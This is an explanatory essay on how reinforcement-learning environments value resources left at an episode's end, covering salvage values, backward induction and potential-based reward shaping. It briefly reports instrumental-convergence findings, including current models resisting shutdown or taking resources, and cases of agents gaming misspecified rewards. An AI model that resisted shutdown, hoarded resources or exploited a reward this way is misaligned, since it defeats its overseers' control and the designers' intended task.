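# How agent environments value the resources left when an episode ends

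## Why does the end of an episode raise a question about leftover resources?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Much of this learning, and much of the testing of finished AI systems, takes place in simulated environments, such as a shop that the program runs for a simulated year or a game with ore to mine and tools to build. Every simulation has to end, and when it does, the program may still hold cash, stock or materials. The designer must decide what those are worth. A *terminal valuation* is any rule that gives credit for them ("terminal" here always means "at the end of the run"). The rule affects which behaviour scores best and what anyone can conclude from watching a trained system accumulate resources.

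### Agents, rewards and episodes

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018). The *agent* is whatever learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number, and a new state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For a trading agent, that means at least the stock on hand and, if the simulation stops on a known day, the number of days left. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

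The agent's aim is to make the *return* as large as possible. In the simplest case the return is just the sum of the rewards still to come. Often a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction could go on forever. It also makes an agent behave as if the interaction had a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. When the number of steps is fixed and known, there is no such uncertainty, and Murphy notes that γ can then be 1. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy.

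An *episode* is one run of the environment, from its starting state to the point where it stops, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. A game of chess has a natural end, but a business or a chemical plant does not, so its episodes end where it is convenient for whoever runs the simulation. Some tasks can be set up either with episodes or without them. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that must keep a pole upright. One can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, or treat all the attempts as one endless task, with discounting and a penalty of 1 for every fall. Both versions favour keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

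The value of an episode's final state is set by convention. In the textbook treatment, that state leads only to itself and yields zero reward, so its value is always zero. The next episode begins independently of how the last one finished. A full warehouse and an empty one are therefore worth the same when the episode ends, unless the designer adds a final reward that depends on the stock left. This is obviously right for chess, since captured pieces have no use after checkmate, but much less obviously right for a warehouse.

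### Resources as means

A warehouse full of goods is useful for what the goods will bring in. Philosophers call this *instrumental value* and contrast it with the value of a *final goal* (a "terminal goal" in some of the AI literature), which an agent values for its own sake. Money is the usual example of a means, and of how a means can become a final goal. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but that people come to want it for itself, so that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it".

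The *instrumental convergence thesis* starts from the observation that some means are useful for nearly any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot. Even a goal as narrow as playing good chess gives the robot reason to acquire computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and tutors. If this generalises, an observer can guess that an agent will gather resources without knowing its final goals, but how far it generalises is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the version of the thesis that concerns power, but also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals, which limits what the thesis can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim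 that resources would help with many goals from the claim that agents will in fact pursue them, which defenders of the thesis tend to conflate. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

The gap between those two claims is narrower for a simulated agent with a single reward function, because nothing else in the reward holds it back. Training favours whatever raises the return, so the reward for holding resources at the end of an episode is rather important.

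### An agent with eight units

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent starts with 8 units of a resource and makes three decisions about how many units to spend on the task. Each unit it spends earns 1 point immediately and is gone. The units it keeps grow by half after every decision, including the third. The episode then ends, and each remaining unit earns L points, a value the designer chooses. Rewards are not discounted, and nothing is random.

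Follow a single unit. Spent at the first decision, it earns 1 point. If the agent keeps it once it has become 1.5 units, and spending it then earns 1.5 points. By the third decision it has become 2.25 units. If the agent never spends it, there are 3.375 units at the end, worth 3.375L. All units are alike, so the agent does best by treating all eight the same way, and four plans cover the ground:

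| Plan | Task points | Units left | Return if L = 0 | Return if L = 0.5 | Return if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything at the first decision | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep once, then spend | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Keep twice, then spend | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Keep every time | 0 | 27 | 0 | 13.5 | 27 |

If leftovers are worth nothing, the best plan is to keep twice and spend 18 units at the last opportunity, for 18 points. Keeping all three times leaves 27 units worth 27L points, which is more than 18 when L exceeds 2/3. The third decision alone gives the same threshold, because a unit spent there earns 1 point and a unit kept becomes 1.5 units worth 1.5L points. Holding x units at the third decision is therefore worth x times the larger of 1 and 1.5L. Each earlier decision multiplies this value by another 1.5, because keeping always beats spending when there is a later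 chance to spend.

Raising L doesn't change how much the agent spends on the task until L reaches the break-even value, when spending drops to zero. The agent spends 18 units at L = 0.66 and none at L = 0.67. The drop is this sharp because, in this simple example, every unit earns the same amount and the task can absorb any number of units. If the tenth unit earned less than the first, spending would fall more gradually as L rose.

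The example also illustrates the convergence thesis on a small scale. With L = 0, the best plan is to keep twice and spend at the end, whether units buy points or anything else at a fixed rate. Keeping therefore serves all of these goals until the third decision, when it becomes a mistake.

### What goes wrong at zero, and what goes wrong at one

Setting L to 0 means the agent scores only by doing the task, which is an advantage, but it also makes leftover resources worthless when the episode ends. Eighteen units that could earn 18 points at the third decision are worth nothing a moment later, although the units themselves haven't changed. In a continuing world, a shop's stock does not become worthless on the night a simulation happens to finish, and a manager who believed it did would let the shelves run empty in the last week. An agent trained in such an environment learns to do the equivalent,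 which is the correct behavior given its reward.

Designers of practical simulators face the same problem. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) describes agents that learn how much stock a retailer should order, using the retailer's historical data as the simulator. The simulated runs have to end, so the leftover inventory needs a final value. The paper's options range from zero, through a fraction of cost, to an estimate of what another policy would go on to earn. The paper argues that an agent will be wary of buying much extra stock if leftovers are thrown away, while a vendor who buys them back at a high price encourages it to buy more. A low value on leftovers gives this agent the same incentive as the agent with eight units, but this agent buys its stock instead of inheriting it, so it orders too little rather than rushing to use up what it has.

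If L is 1, a unit in hand counts as much as a unit spent. The agent ends with 27 units, the highest possible score, without doing any of the task. Sutton and Barto warn against this failure, advising designers to reward what they want achieved, not their ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them but lose the game.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop an agent from pursuing the goal. Its example is an environment that has three states and never ends. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step and it can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M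 and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which averages about 0.97 points per step if, for example, ε is 0.01 and M is 100. Suppose the designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal and mistakenly sets the reward there to 5, a twentieth of M. Under this faulty reward, an agent that keeps moving averages only about 1.03 points per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its average under the true reward is −1, the lowest of any policy.

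An agent trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a reward function learned from human judgements, climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key it needed and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward.

The misplaced reward in the three-state environment closely parallels credit for leftovers, but it arrives at every step, forever, whereas credit for leftovers arrives once. That is one reason a small bonus does so much harm there while a small L does none in the 8-unit example. How much credit is too much depends on the environment, and the break-even value of 2/3 applies only to the 8-unit example.

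Rewarding the agent for the intermediate state was an error, but giving it 1 point per leftover unit may not be. Suppose the designer stopped the simulation after three decisions because computing time ran short, and a fourth and last decision would otherwise have followed. The agent would have reached that decision with 27 units and spent them for 27 points, so L = 1 gives it exactly the return it would have earned. Keeping every unit was the right plan, and an agent that spent its 18 units at the third decision lost 9 points. If a fifth decision would also have followed, the right L would have been 1.5. The right L is the *continuation value* of a unit, the reward it would have earned had the episode gone on. Nobody can determine this value from the three decisions that took place, because it depends on what the designer thinks the simulation represents.

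### For use, or for the holding itself?

Two designers could run identical code with L = 1 and get identical agents, each finishing with 27 units and no task points. If the first designer is modelling a business that continues after the cut-off, the 27 units are working capital. The second may be modelling a job that really ends after three decisions, in which case the units are useless and the agent collected them because the scoring rule rewarded holding them. Since the code and behaviour are the same, they do not show whether the agent accumulates resources to use them or because holding them is rewarded. The later argument about what such tests can identify builds on this point.

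Like Mill's miser, an agent rewarded for its holdings over many episodes might also come to treat having them as a final goal, and keep collecting where doing so earns no reward. Behaviour alone is poor evidence here too. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten current models and found shortcuts of the kind the convergence thesis predicts, such as resisting shutdown or taking resources, in 86 of 1,680 samples. The paper uses its label for these shortcuts only to describe the type of action, not its cause.

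In the 8-unit example, the agent keeps everything at the first two decisions for any L from 0 to 1, because growth alone makes that worthwhile. The plans differ only at the third decision, when a kept unit has no further use inside the episode. Any reason the agent has to keep it must come from L or from something the agent brought to the episode.

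## What is a leftover unit worth?

In the example with eight units, the designer could set L to any value, but retailers have to settle on a number. A shop that orders Christmas cards in October will have some left in January, and how many it should order depends partly on what each leftover card will bring in. Operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, calls this amount the *salvage value*, a fixed price per leftover unit that is usually below what the unit cost.

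### One selling season

The modern form of the problem goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951). An organisation chooses how much to stock for one period, knowing only the probability distribution of demand. Each unit it delivers brings in a fixed amount, each unit it stocks costs money to buy and store, and running out carries a penalty. The best stock level is where the cost of one more unit equals what that unit is expected to earn. Arrow and colleagues assume that meeting demand after the period brings no benefit, so leftover units have no salvage value, as when L was 0.

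Later versions add a salvage value and go by the name of the *newsvendor model*, after a seller who buys papers in the morning and cannot restock. The rule for the best order is easiest to derive one unit at a time, as lecture slides from Georgia Tech do. Let p be the selling price, c the cost of a unit and s its salvage value. If demand is high enough to sell the last unit in an order of q, the seller gains p − c on it. If not, the seller recovers only s and loses c − s. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is no more than q, which is also the probability that a stock of q meets all demand. The last unit then has an expected gain of

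(1 − F(q))(p − c) − F(q)(c − s)

This falls as q grows, because later units are less likely to sell. The seller should keep adding units until it reaches zero, which happens when

F(q) = (p − c) / (p − s)

Suppose p is 10, c is 6 and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so that F(q) is q/100. With s = 0, the ratio is 4/10 and the best order is 40. The table gives the best order for other salvage values. The score in the last column is the expected profit, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Determination of Expected Profit for Newsboy for Uniform Demand* defines as sales revenue plus the salvage value of the leftovers, minus the cost of the order.

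| Salvage value | Best order | Expected sales | Expected leftovers | Cash from trading | Score with leftovers credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 (half of cost) | 57 | 41 | 16 | 65 | 114 |
| 5.1 (85% of cost) | 82 | 48 | 33 | −7 | 163 |
| 6 (equal to cost) | 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 | 200 |

Crediting each leftover unit at 85% of its cost doubles the order to 82. The score also doubles, but the average trading surplus falls from 80 to a small loss. Ordering 82 is right if the leftovers really are worth 5.1 each. If nobody will ever buy or use them, the credit rewards the seller for buying worthless stock.

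The order rises smoothly with the salvage value s, without the sudden switch seen in the eight-unit example, but not at a constant rate. Raising s from 0 to 3 adds 17 units to the order, and raising it from 5.1 to 6 adds 18. An error in s therefore distorts the order most when s is close to cost.

When s equals c, an unsold unit costs the seller nothing. An order of 100 covers the largest possible demand, but an order of 500 scores the same. Unless the environment charges for holding stock, the agent has no incentive to stop at 100. If s is above c, every unsold unit makes a profit, so a larger order always earns more and no order size is optimal.

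### When the shop opens again tomorrow

Most goods, unlike newspapers, still have value the next day. In Arrow and colleagues' second model, unsold stock carries over and the organisation can reorder at regular intervals. Its total expected loss is the loss in the first period plus the discounted expected loss from starting the next period with whatever is left. The process never ends, so nobody has to choose a price for leftovers, because their worth follows from what happens in later periods.

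A simulation that stops needs the finite version of this calculation. Lecture notes from a course in agricultural economics, Texas A&M's *A more formal introduction to Dynamic Programming and Numerical DP* (2024), write it as a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With the symbols of the previous section, it is

V_t(x) = max over a of E[ r_t(x, a) + γ V_{t+1}(x′) ]

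V_{T+1}(x) = S(x)

Here x is the state, which might be just the stock on hand, a is the action, r_t is the reward at step t, x′ is the state that follows, and T is the last step. E is the average over whatever is random. The terminal function S assigns a value to every state in which the episode can end. A fixed salvage value is the special case S(x) = sx. The equation is solved by *backward induction*, which computes V_T from S, then V_{T−1} from V_T, and so on back to the first step.

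A variant of the newsvendor problem in which goods keep from day to day shows the effect of a terminal value of zero. The seller can order every morning, unsold goods carry over free of charge, unmet demand is lost, and there is no discounting. The price, cost and demand are as before, and S is 0.

The last day is the one-season problem with no salvage value, so the seller stocks up to 40. Each of the first 40 units left over from the day before is worth 6, because it saves the seller from buying one at that price in the morning. The seller wouldn't have bought any units beyond those, so each is worth only its expected revenue on the last day, which is 5.9 for the 41st, 2 for the 80th and nothing for the 100th. With leftovers valued this way, the best stock for the second-last day is 80. Repeating the calculation gives 97 for the third-last day and 99.9 for the fourth-last.

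Far from the end, each leftover unit saves the seller from buying another at 6. The seller then faces a newsvendor problem in which the salvage value equals the cost, and the best stock level is 100. It stays there for most of the run, then drops to 97, 80 and 40 in the last three days. Demand doesn't change over those days, and the seller cuts stock only because S is 0.

Replacing S(x) = 0 with S(x) = 6x removes the run-down. A leftover unit is then worth the same on the last evening as on every earlier one, so the seller stocks up to 100 every day, including the last.

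The same repair works in general. Suppose the real problem continues past step T, and let W_t be its value function at step t. The designer stops the simulation at step T and sets S equal to W_{T+1}, which is the continuation value from the previous section, defined for a whole state instead of a single unit. At step T, the agent maximises r_T + γW_{T+1} in both the short problem and the long one, so the best actions are the same and V_T equals W_T. The same argument applies at step T − 1 and at each earlier step, so the two problems have the same best plan through step T.

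If every episode has the same length, S only has to match W_{T+1} in how much more one final state is worth than another. For stock, this means the value added by one more unit. S and W_{T+1} can differ by a constant because adding, say, 1,000 points to every final state raises the return of every plan by the same amount and changes no decision.

Finding W_{T+1} exactly, however, means solving the full problem that the designer wanted to cut short. Production planners have tried to approximate it. They often plan only a few weeks ahead, because longer plans rely on worse forecasts and need more computation, and their models tend to run stock down to zero at the end of the plan. In the long run this leads to shortages or too many costly production set-ups. Fisher and colleagues (2001), in *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, added a value for the ending stock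 to the short model. If demand in every period equals its long-run average, the short plan then matches the long-run optimum. In tests where the planner kept revising the plan, the method beat two standard ones under most demand patterns, provided the horizon was not too short.

*A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (van den Heuvel and Wagelmans, 2002) repeated the tests and added a simple method that had the same information about later demand. Much of the reported advantage came from this information, which the two standard methods had lacked. For some demand patterns, there were better ways to use it than pricing the ending stock. A terminal value is a forecast expressed as a price, so a designer who has no idea what would have happened after the cut-off cannot get a good value from the formula.

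### How far back the end reaches

A designer who cannot find the right terminal function might make the episode longer. Texas A&M's notes explain why this helps. Someone with 100 units of a resource and four days to use them would change plans if given a fifth day, but if they had 100 years, one more day would hardly change what they do today.

Discounting limits how much an error in S affects the values of earlier states. Suppose S is wrong by at most e points in any state. One step of backward induction averages over the possible next states, multiplies by γ and takes a maximum. Averaging and taking a maximum can't increase the largest error, so after n steps it is at most γⁿe. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 points at the end changes the value by at most 82 points twenty steps earlier and at most 5 points three hundred steps earlier. If rewards and S are both bounded, the value of the first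 state therefore approaches its infinite-horizon value as the episode gets longer, whichever S the designer chose.

Decisions can settle even sooner than values, because the best action depends only on how the options compare. *Infinite-Horizon Dynamic Programming Models* points out that the comparison between two first actions may be quite insensitive to anything beyond the first few periods.

Stock and money often have no upper limit, and then discounting may not make L unimportant, even over a long horizon. In the example of the agent with eight units, units grow by half at every step. If γ is 0.6, keeping a unit for one step multiplies its discounted worth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so credit for leftovers fades as the episode gets longer. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 1.35, so the credit grows as the episode gets longer.

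Mathematicians have therefore looked for conditions under which convergence still holds. Some require the terminal function to lie entirely above or below the true infinite-horizon value. Feinberg and Lewis (2015), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, study problems in which costs can grow without limit, as storage costs do, but cannot fall below some floor. Under further technical conditions, they prove that finite-horizon values converge even with non-zero terminal costs, and that the best finite-horizon actions converge to the best infinite-horizon ones. They add terminal costs to finite problems to prove that a familiar inventory rule (when stock falls below one level, order up to another) is optimal in the long run if discounting is light.

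All of these theorems concern decisions made long before the end. That suits a planner who makes a new plan every week and carries out only the first week of each one. But an agent in a simulated environment plays its episode through to the last step, and both its training and its score include the final days. A longer episode makes those days a smaller share of the whole without changing what happens in them. In the shop above, stock is noticeably low for three days, which is less than 1% of a simulated year but almost a third of a ten-day run. Assets that pay off slowly affect decisions much further from the end. If a machine takes 200 days to earn back its price and counts for nothing at the end, no agent should buy one in the last 200 days.

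### Four ways to set the price

Designers mostly choose from four rules. The table applies them to the last day in the shop, assuming a liquidator pays 3 per unit.

| Rule | Credit per leftover unit | Stock on the last day | When the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 40 | The goods perish, or the shop closes and nobody will take them |
| Liquidation price | 3 | 57 | The shop closes and sells off its stock |
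| Purchase cost | 6 | 100 | The shop reopens and each leftover replaces a purchase at the same price |
| Continuation value, if storage costs 0.9 a night | 5.1 | 82 | Whenever the designer knows what would have followed |

Each of the first three rules is a guess about the future and gives the continuation value if that guess is correct. The salvage value of 5.1, which looked arbitrary in the one-season problem, is exactly right for a shop that reopens the next day and pays 0.9 to store a unit overnight.

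Valuing leftover units at zero keeps the score a measure of finished work, but it also leads agents to run down their resources in the last days. Anyone who doesn't know about this terminal rule may mistake that behavior for poor planning.

A liquidation price is what the assets would bring if everything stopped now, which may depend on their condition. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) credits stock in the warehouse at salvage value but gives nothing for half-finished goods or deliveries still in transit. Under such a rule, an agent should stop ordering materials some time before the end, since any that arrive too late are a total loss.

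Purchase cost is convenient because the simulator already has the figure, but the next decision depends on the cost of replacing the unit, which differs from the purchase cost once prices move. If the agent paid 9 for a unit it could have bought for 6, having that unit saves it only 6 tomorrow. Crediting the full 9 would hide the bad purchase, and an agent that expects to get back whatever it paid has little reason to look for a good price.

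The continuation value is correct by definition, but the designer can compute it only in a small problem. In a large one, the designer has to estimate it, usually with a function learned from experience, and the estimate introduces errors.

### The first leftover and the hundredth

Environments that value leftovers at zero, a liquidation price or purchase cost usually give every leftover unit the same credit, however many there are. This is fine for cash in an environment that keeps score in money, but it overstates what a large holding of most other things is worth. In the shop with S = 0, each of the first 40 units in stock on the morning of the last day was worth 6, but the hundredth was worth nothing because demand almost never reached 100 units.

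Selling the leftovers doesn't solve the problem, since a large quantity sells only at a lower price. Cachon and Kök (2007), in *Implementation of the Newsvendor Model with Clearance Pricing*, give the example of Sport Obermeyer, a maker of ski clothing that sold its leftover stock at an average loss of 8% of the price. A salvage value based on that 8% would depend on the order quantity it is supposed to help choose. If the company had ordered twice as many parkas, it would have had to offer deeper discounts to clear them, and the loss would have been larger.

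The newsvendor example shows how this goes wrong. The price is still 10, the cost is 6 and demand ranges from 0 to 100, but the seller now holds a clearance sale at the end of the season, where selling n leftovers requires a price of 8 − 0.1n. Twenty leftovers sell for 6 each and bring in 120. Twenty-one sell for 5.9 each and bring in 123.9, so the extra unit adds 3.9 although it sells for 5.9. Selling more than forty would reduce the total, so the seller throws the rest away.

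The best order in this case is 56. Suppose the seller starts there, keeps records over many seasons and finds that leftovers fetched 5.25 each on average. The newsvendor formula gives an order of 84 for this salvage value. Larger orders mean deeper discounts, so the average drops to about 4.27 and the next order is 70. The process settles at an order of 74 and an average of 4.58. The seller then sees no sign of a mistake, because leftovers fetch the same average price that the seller put into the formula. But the expected profit is 120, compared with 135 for an order of 56.

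Cachon and Kök prove that, under their assumptions about clearance demand, using the average revenue per leftover unit always leads to an order that is too large. Sometimes the average at the best order is even higher than the cost of a unit, and then the formula sets no limit on the order. Using the expected *marginal* revenue does lead to the right order. This is what one more leftover unit would add to clearance revenue, after allowing for the lower price on all the others. In the example it is 2.86, compared with the 5.25 in the seller's records. A designer who based the credit for leftovers on what earlier agents' leftovers had fetched could end up in the same loop.

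A terminal function that flattens out as stock grows, so that the hundredth unit adds less than the first, solves this problem only if the amount left over is all that matters. Often demand matters too. Cachon and Kök compare two sellers with 99 units left. One ordered 100 and sold 1, and the other ordered 10,100 and sold 10,001. If early sales help predict later ones, the second seller's 99 units are worth far more. A function of stock alone assigns both sellers' units the same value, so an accurate terminal function also has to account for what was learned about demand during the season.

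## When does an end-of-episode bonus change the best policy?

A terminal function rewards the agent once, when the episode ends, but some environments reward changes in the agent's holdings as they happen. A trading simulator can use each day's change in net worth as the reward, and a game can use the change in a running score, as in some experiments with StarCraft II. The agent then gets feedback long before it would get any reward from the task itself. Adding up the rewards shows that such an environment has a terminal valuation, even though it has no explicit rule for the end of the episode.

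### Extra rewards that cancel out

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide learning, and it can easily change what the agent learns to do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress. The agent rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly.

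Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Moving to a state with a higher potential adds reward and moving back subtracts about as much, so riding in circles brings no lasting gain. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, the agent got stuck because it earned 5 points for every step in the intermediate state. Without discounting, giving that state a potential of 5 instead would have earned the agent 5 points for entering, nothing for staying and −5 for leaving.

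Ng and colleagues proved that such payments leave the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind of extra reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the environment. Their guarantee covers tasks that never end or that always end in the same state. Adding up the payments shows what further condition is needed when episodes can end in many different states.

Suppose an episode of n steps passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

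[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where only the start and end of a path matter. With discounting, the number of steps matters too.

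The agent doesn't choose s₀, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), goes to zero in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In an episode that ends, this term remains, and the agent's actions influence the final state sₙ. The term is therefore an end-of-episode bonus, with Φ in place of the previous section's terminal function S.

### The eight units again

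In the eight-unit example, suppose L is 0 and the agent has a potential of 1 per unit held. Because there is no discounting, the agent receives the change in its holdings at each step.

| Plan | Task points | Payments for changes in holdings | Total | Total if the final potential is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything at the first decision | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep once, then spend | 12 | 4 − 12 = −8 | 4 | 4 |
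| Keep twice, then spend | 18 | 4 + 6 − 18 = −8 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep every time | 0 | 4 + 6 + 9 = 19 | 19 | −8 |

Now, keeping everything scores 19 and spending at the third decision scores 10. Each total is 8 points lower than the same plan's return with L = 1, so rewarding every change in holdings has the same effect on the agent's choice as a bonus of 1 point per leftover unit at the end.

In the last column, the potential of the final state is zero, whatever the agent holds there. The agent that keeps everything then receives 0 − 18 at the last step instead of 27 − 18, so it loses everything it had earned for its holdings, and its added rewards total −8. That total is now the same under every plan, so spending at the third decision is best again, as it was before the designer added any rewards.

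Without discounting, a non-zero final potential changes the best plan only when another plan's advantage in final potential is larger than its disadvantage in task reward. Here that happens above 2/3 of a point per unit, the same threshold as for L.

### The condition on the last state

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which a potential changes the best policy. An agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first state and 1,000γ for the second. The second state therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

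The remedy is to set Φ(sₙ) to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ applies this to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where the last state may be an ordinary one. For example, a full warehouse can have a high potential on day 200, but its potential must be zero if the simulation stops in that state on day 365. With several agents, a large potential on a bad final state can create a new equilibrium in which all the agents head for that state and none gains by changing its policy alone.

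Leaving out the last shaping reward, which Grześ proposed in earlier work, does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The sum then ends one state earlier, at γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁), so the agent still receives a bonus for what it holds just before its final decision.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition. From step t onwards, shaping adds γⁿ⁻ᵗΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₜ) to the return. The best policy stays the same if the expected value of this amount does not depend on the action at step t. A final potential of zero meets the condition. So does a scheme that gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode and takes all of them back at the end, provided each bonus depends only on what has happened so far.

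Recent papers repeat the requirement that the potential be zero at terminal states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero at terminal states as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. Bahrpeyma requires only that the remaining term not depend on actions, and credits this condition to Grześ rather than to the original theorem.

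The condition is still easy to miss. Yang (2026), in *PhysEDA*, trains an agent to place capacitors on a chip, using a simulator that gives a reward only once all of them are in place. Yang adds a shaping reward based on a potential that favours capacitors that are close to a measuring point and spread out. Yang claims that no choice of potential changes the best policy, but the proof compares only runs that end in the same state. In this task the final state is the finished layout, which the agent chooses, so the last term is a bonus for layouts that the potential favours. Shaping improved the score on the larger chip by about 11%. Yang also reduces the weight on the shaping reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes learning on the original reward. This removes the bias, which the theorem does not rule out here.

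In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) deliberately leave the final potential non-zero. They first solve a simplified version of a task, such as moving between rooms instead of steering through them, and use its value function as the potential for the full task. If the only reward is for reaching a goal and the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. With a non-zero final potential, the return reflects how close the agent came, which can speed up learning.

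Because shaped rewards may also change the best policy, Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. With a suitable learning algorithm, the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task. A designer who adds a bonus for the resources left at the end of an episode, then deploys the agent trained on it, has no second learner to correct the bias.

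This assumes that the original reward is the one worth preserving. In the shop that reopens the next day, the agent would still run down its stock in the last three days if shaping used a final potential of zero, but not if it used a final potential of 6 per unit. Whether the last term is an error or a repair depends on whether the designer wanted to change the value of leftovers.

### Progress in net worth and final net worth

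Without discounting, a reward for each change in net worth and a single reward for final net worth differ in total only by the starting net worth. The agent cannot affect that amount, so both give it the same incentive. Switching from one to the other may make learning faster or slower, but does not make accumulation less worthwhile.

The single-season seller buys units at 6, sells them at 10, and earns a credit of 5.1 for each leftover. Suppose the environment instead rewards every change in net worth and values stock at 5.1 a unit. The seller then loses 0.9 when it buys a unit and gains 4.9 when it sells one. Each unit sold still earns 4 in total, and each unit left over still loses 0.9, as with a single credit at the end. The best order is 82 under both schemes, compared with 40 when leftovers are worth nothing. Even if the reward is called "daily profit", it still includes a terminal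 valuation through the price used to value the stock.

The equivalence also requires the environment to penalize losses at the same rate as it rewards gains. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid to reach a goal. In one condition, the agents received a bonus for getting closer but no penalty for moving away. They failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this bonus, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. An environment that rewards additions to stock but doesn't penalize reductions encourages the same behaviour, since the agent can sell goods and buy them back.

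### What discounting changes

With discounting, the plain change in net worth, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is no longer potential-based. It exceeds the potential-based reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the agent receives an extra reward at each step equal to 1% of its net worth if γ is 0.99. Setting the final potential to zero does not remove this extra reward from earlier steps.

Suppose kept units in the eight-unit example grow by only 5% per decision and γ is 0.9. Spending everything at once earns 8 points. Waiting until the third decision earns 8.82 points, but these are worth only 7.14 after discounting, so the agent should spend at once. Now suppose the agent also receives a reward equal to each change in holdings, without γ in the formula and with a final potential of zero. Spending at once scores 8 − 8 = 0. Waiting brings rewards of 0.4 and 0.42, and at the third decision the points earned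 cancel the penalty for the units spent. The discounted total is 0.78, so the agent waits. With γ in the formula, spending at once totals 0 and waiting totals −0.86, so the agent correctly spends at once.

Discounting gives the last-state term less weight the further the agent is from the end of the episode, as with any terminal value. In a simulated year with γ = 0.99 per day, the term's weight is about 2.6% on the first day and 99% on the last.

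### When episodes differ in length

Without discounting, the sum of the changes in net worth doesn't depend on the number of steps, so rewarding those changes is still equivalent to rewarding final net worth, even when episodes differ in length. Grześ shows that in this case the final potential can also take any value, as long as it is the same in every final state.

With discounting, even a constant bonus can change the best policy if the agent can influence when the episode ends. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of 1,000 points for every final state is worth 904 after 10 steps and 366 after 100, which gives the agent a reason to finish early. Adding the same amount to every reward causes a similar problem, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the missing zero at the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their end.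 Rewarding an agent each day for the *level* of its net worth, instead of the change, has this effect even without discounting.

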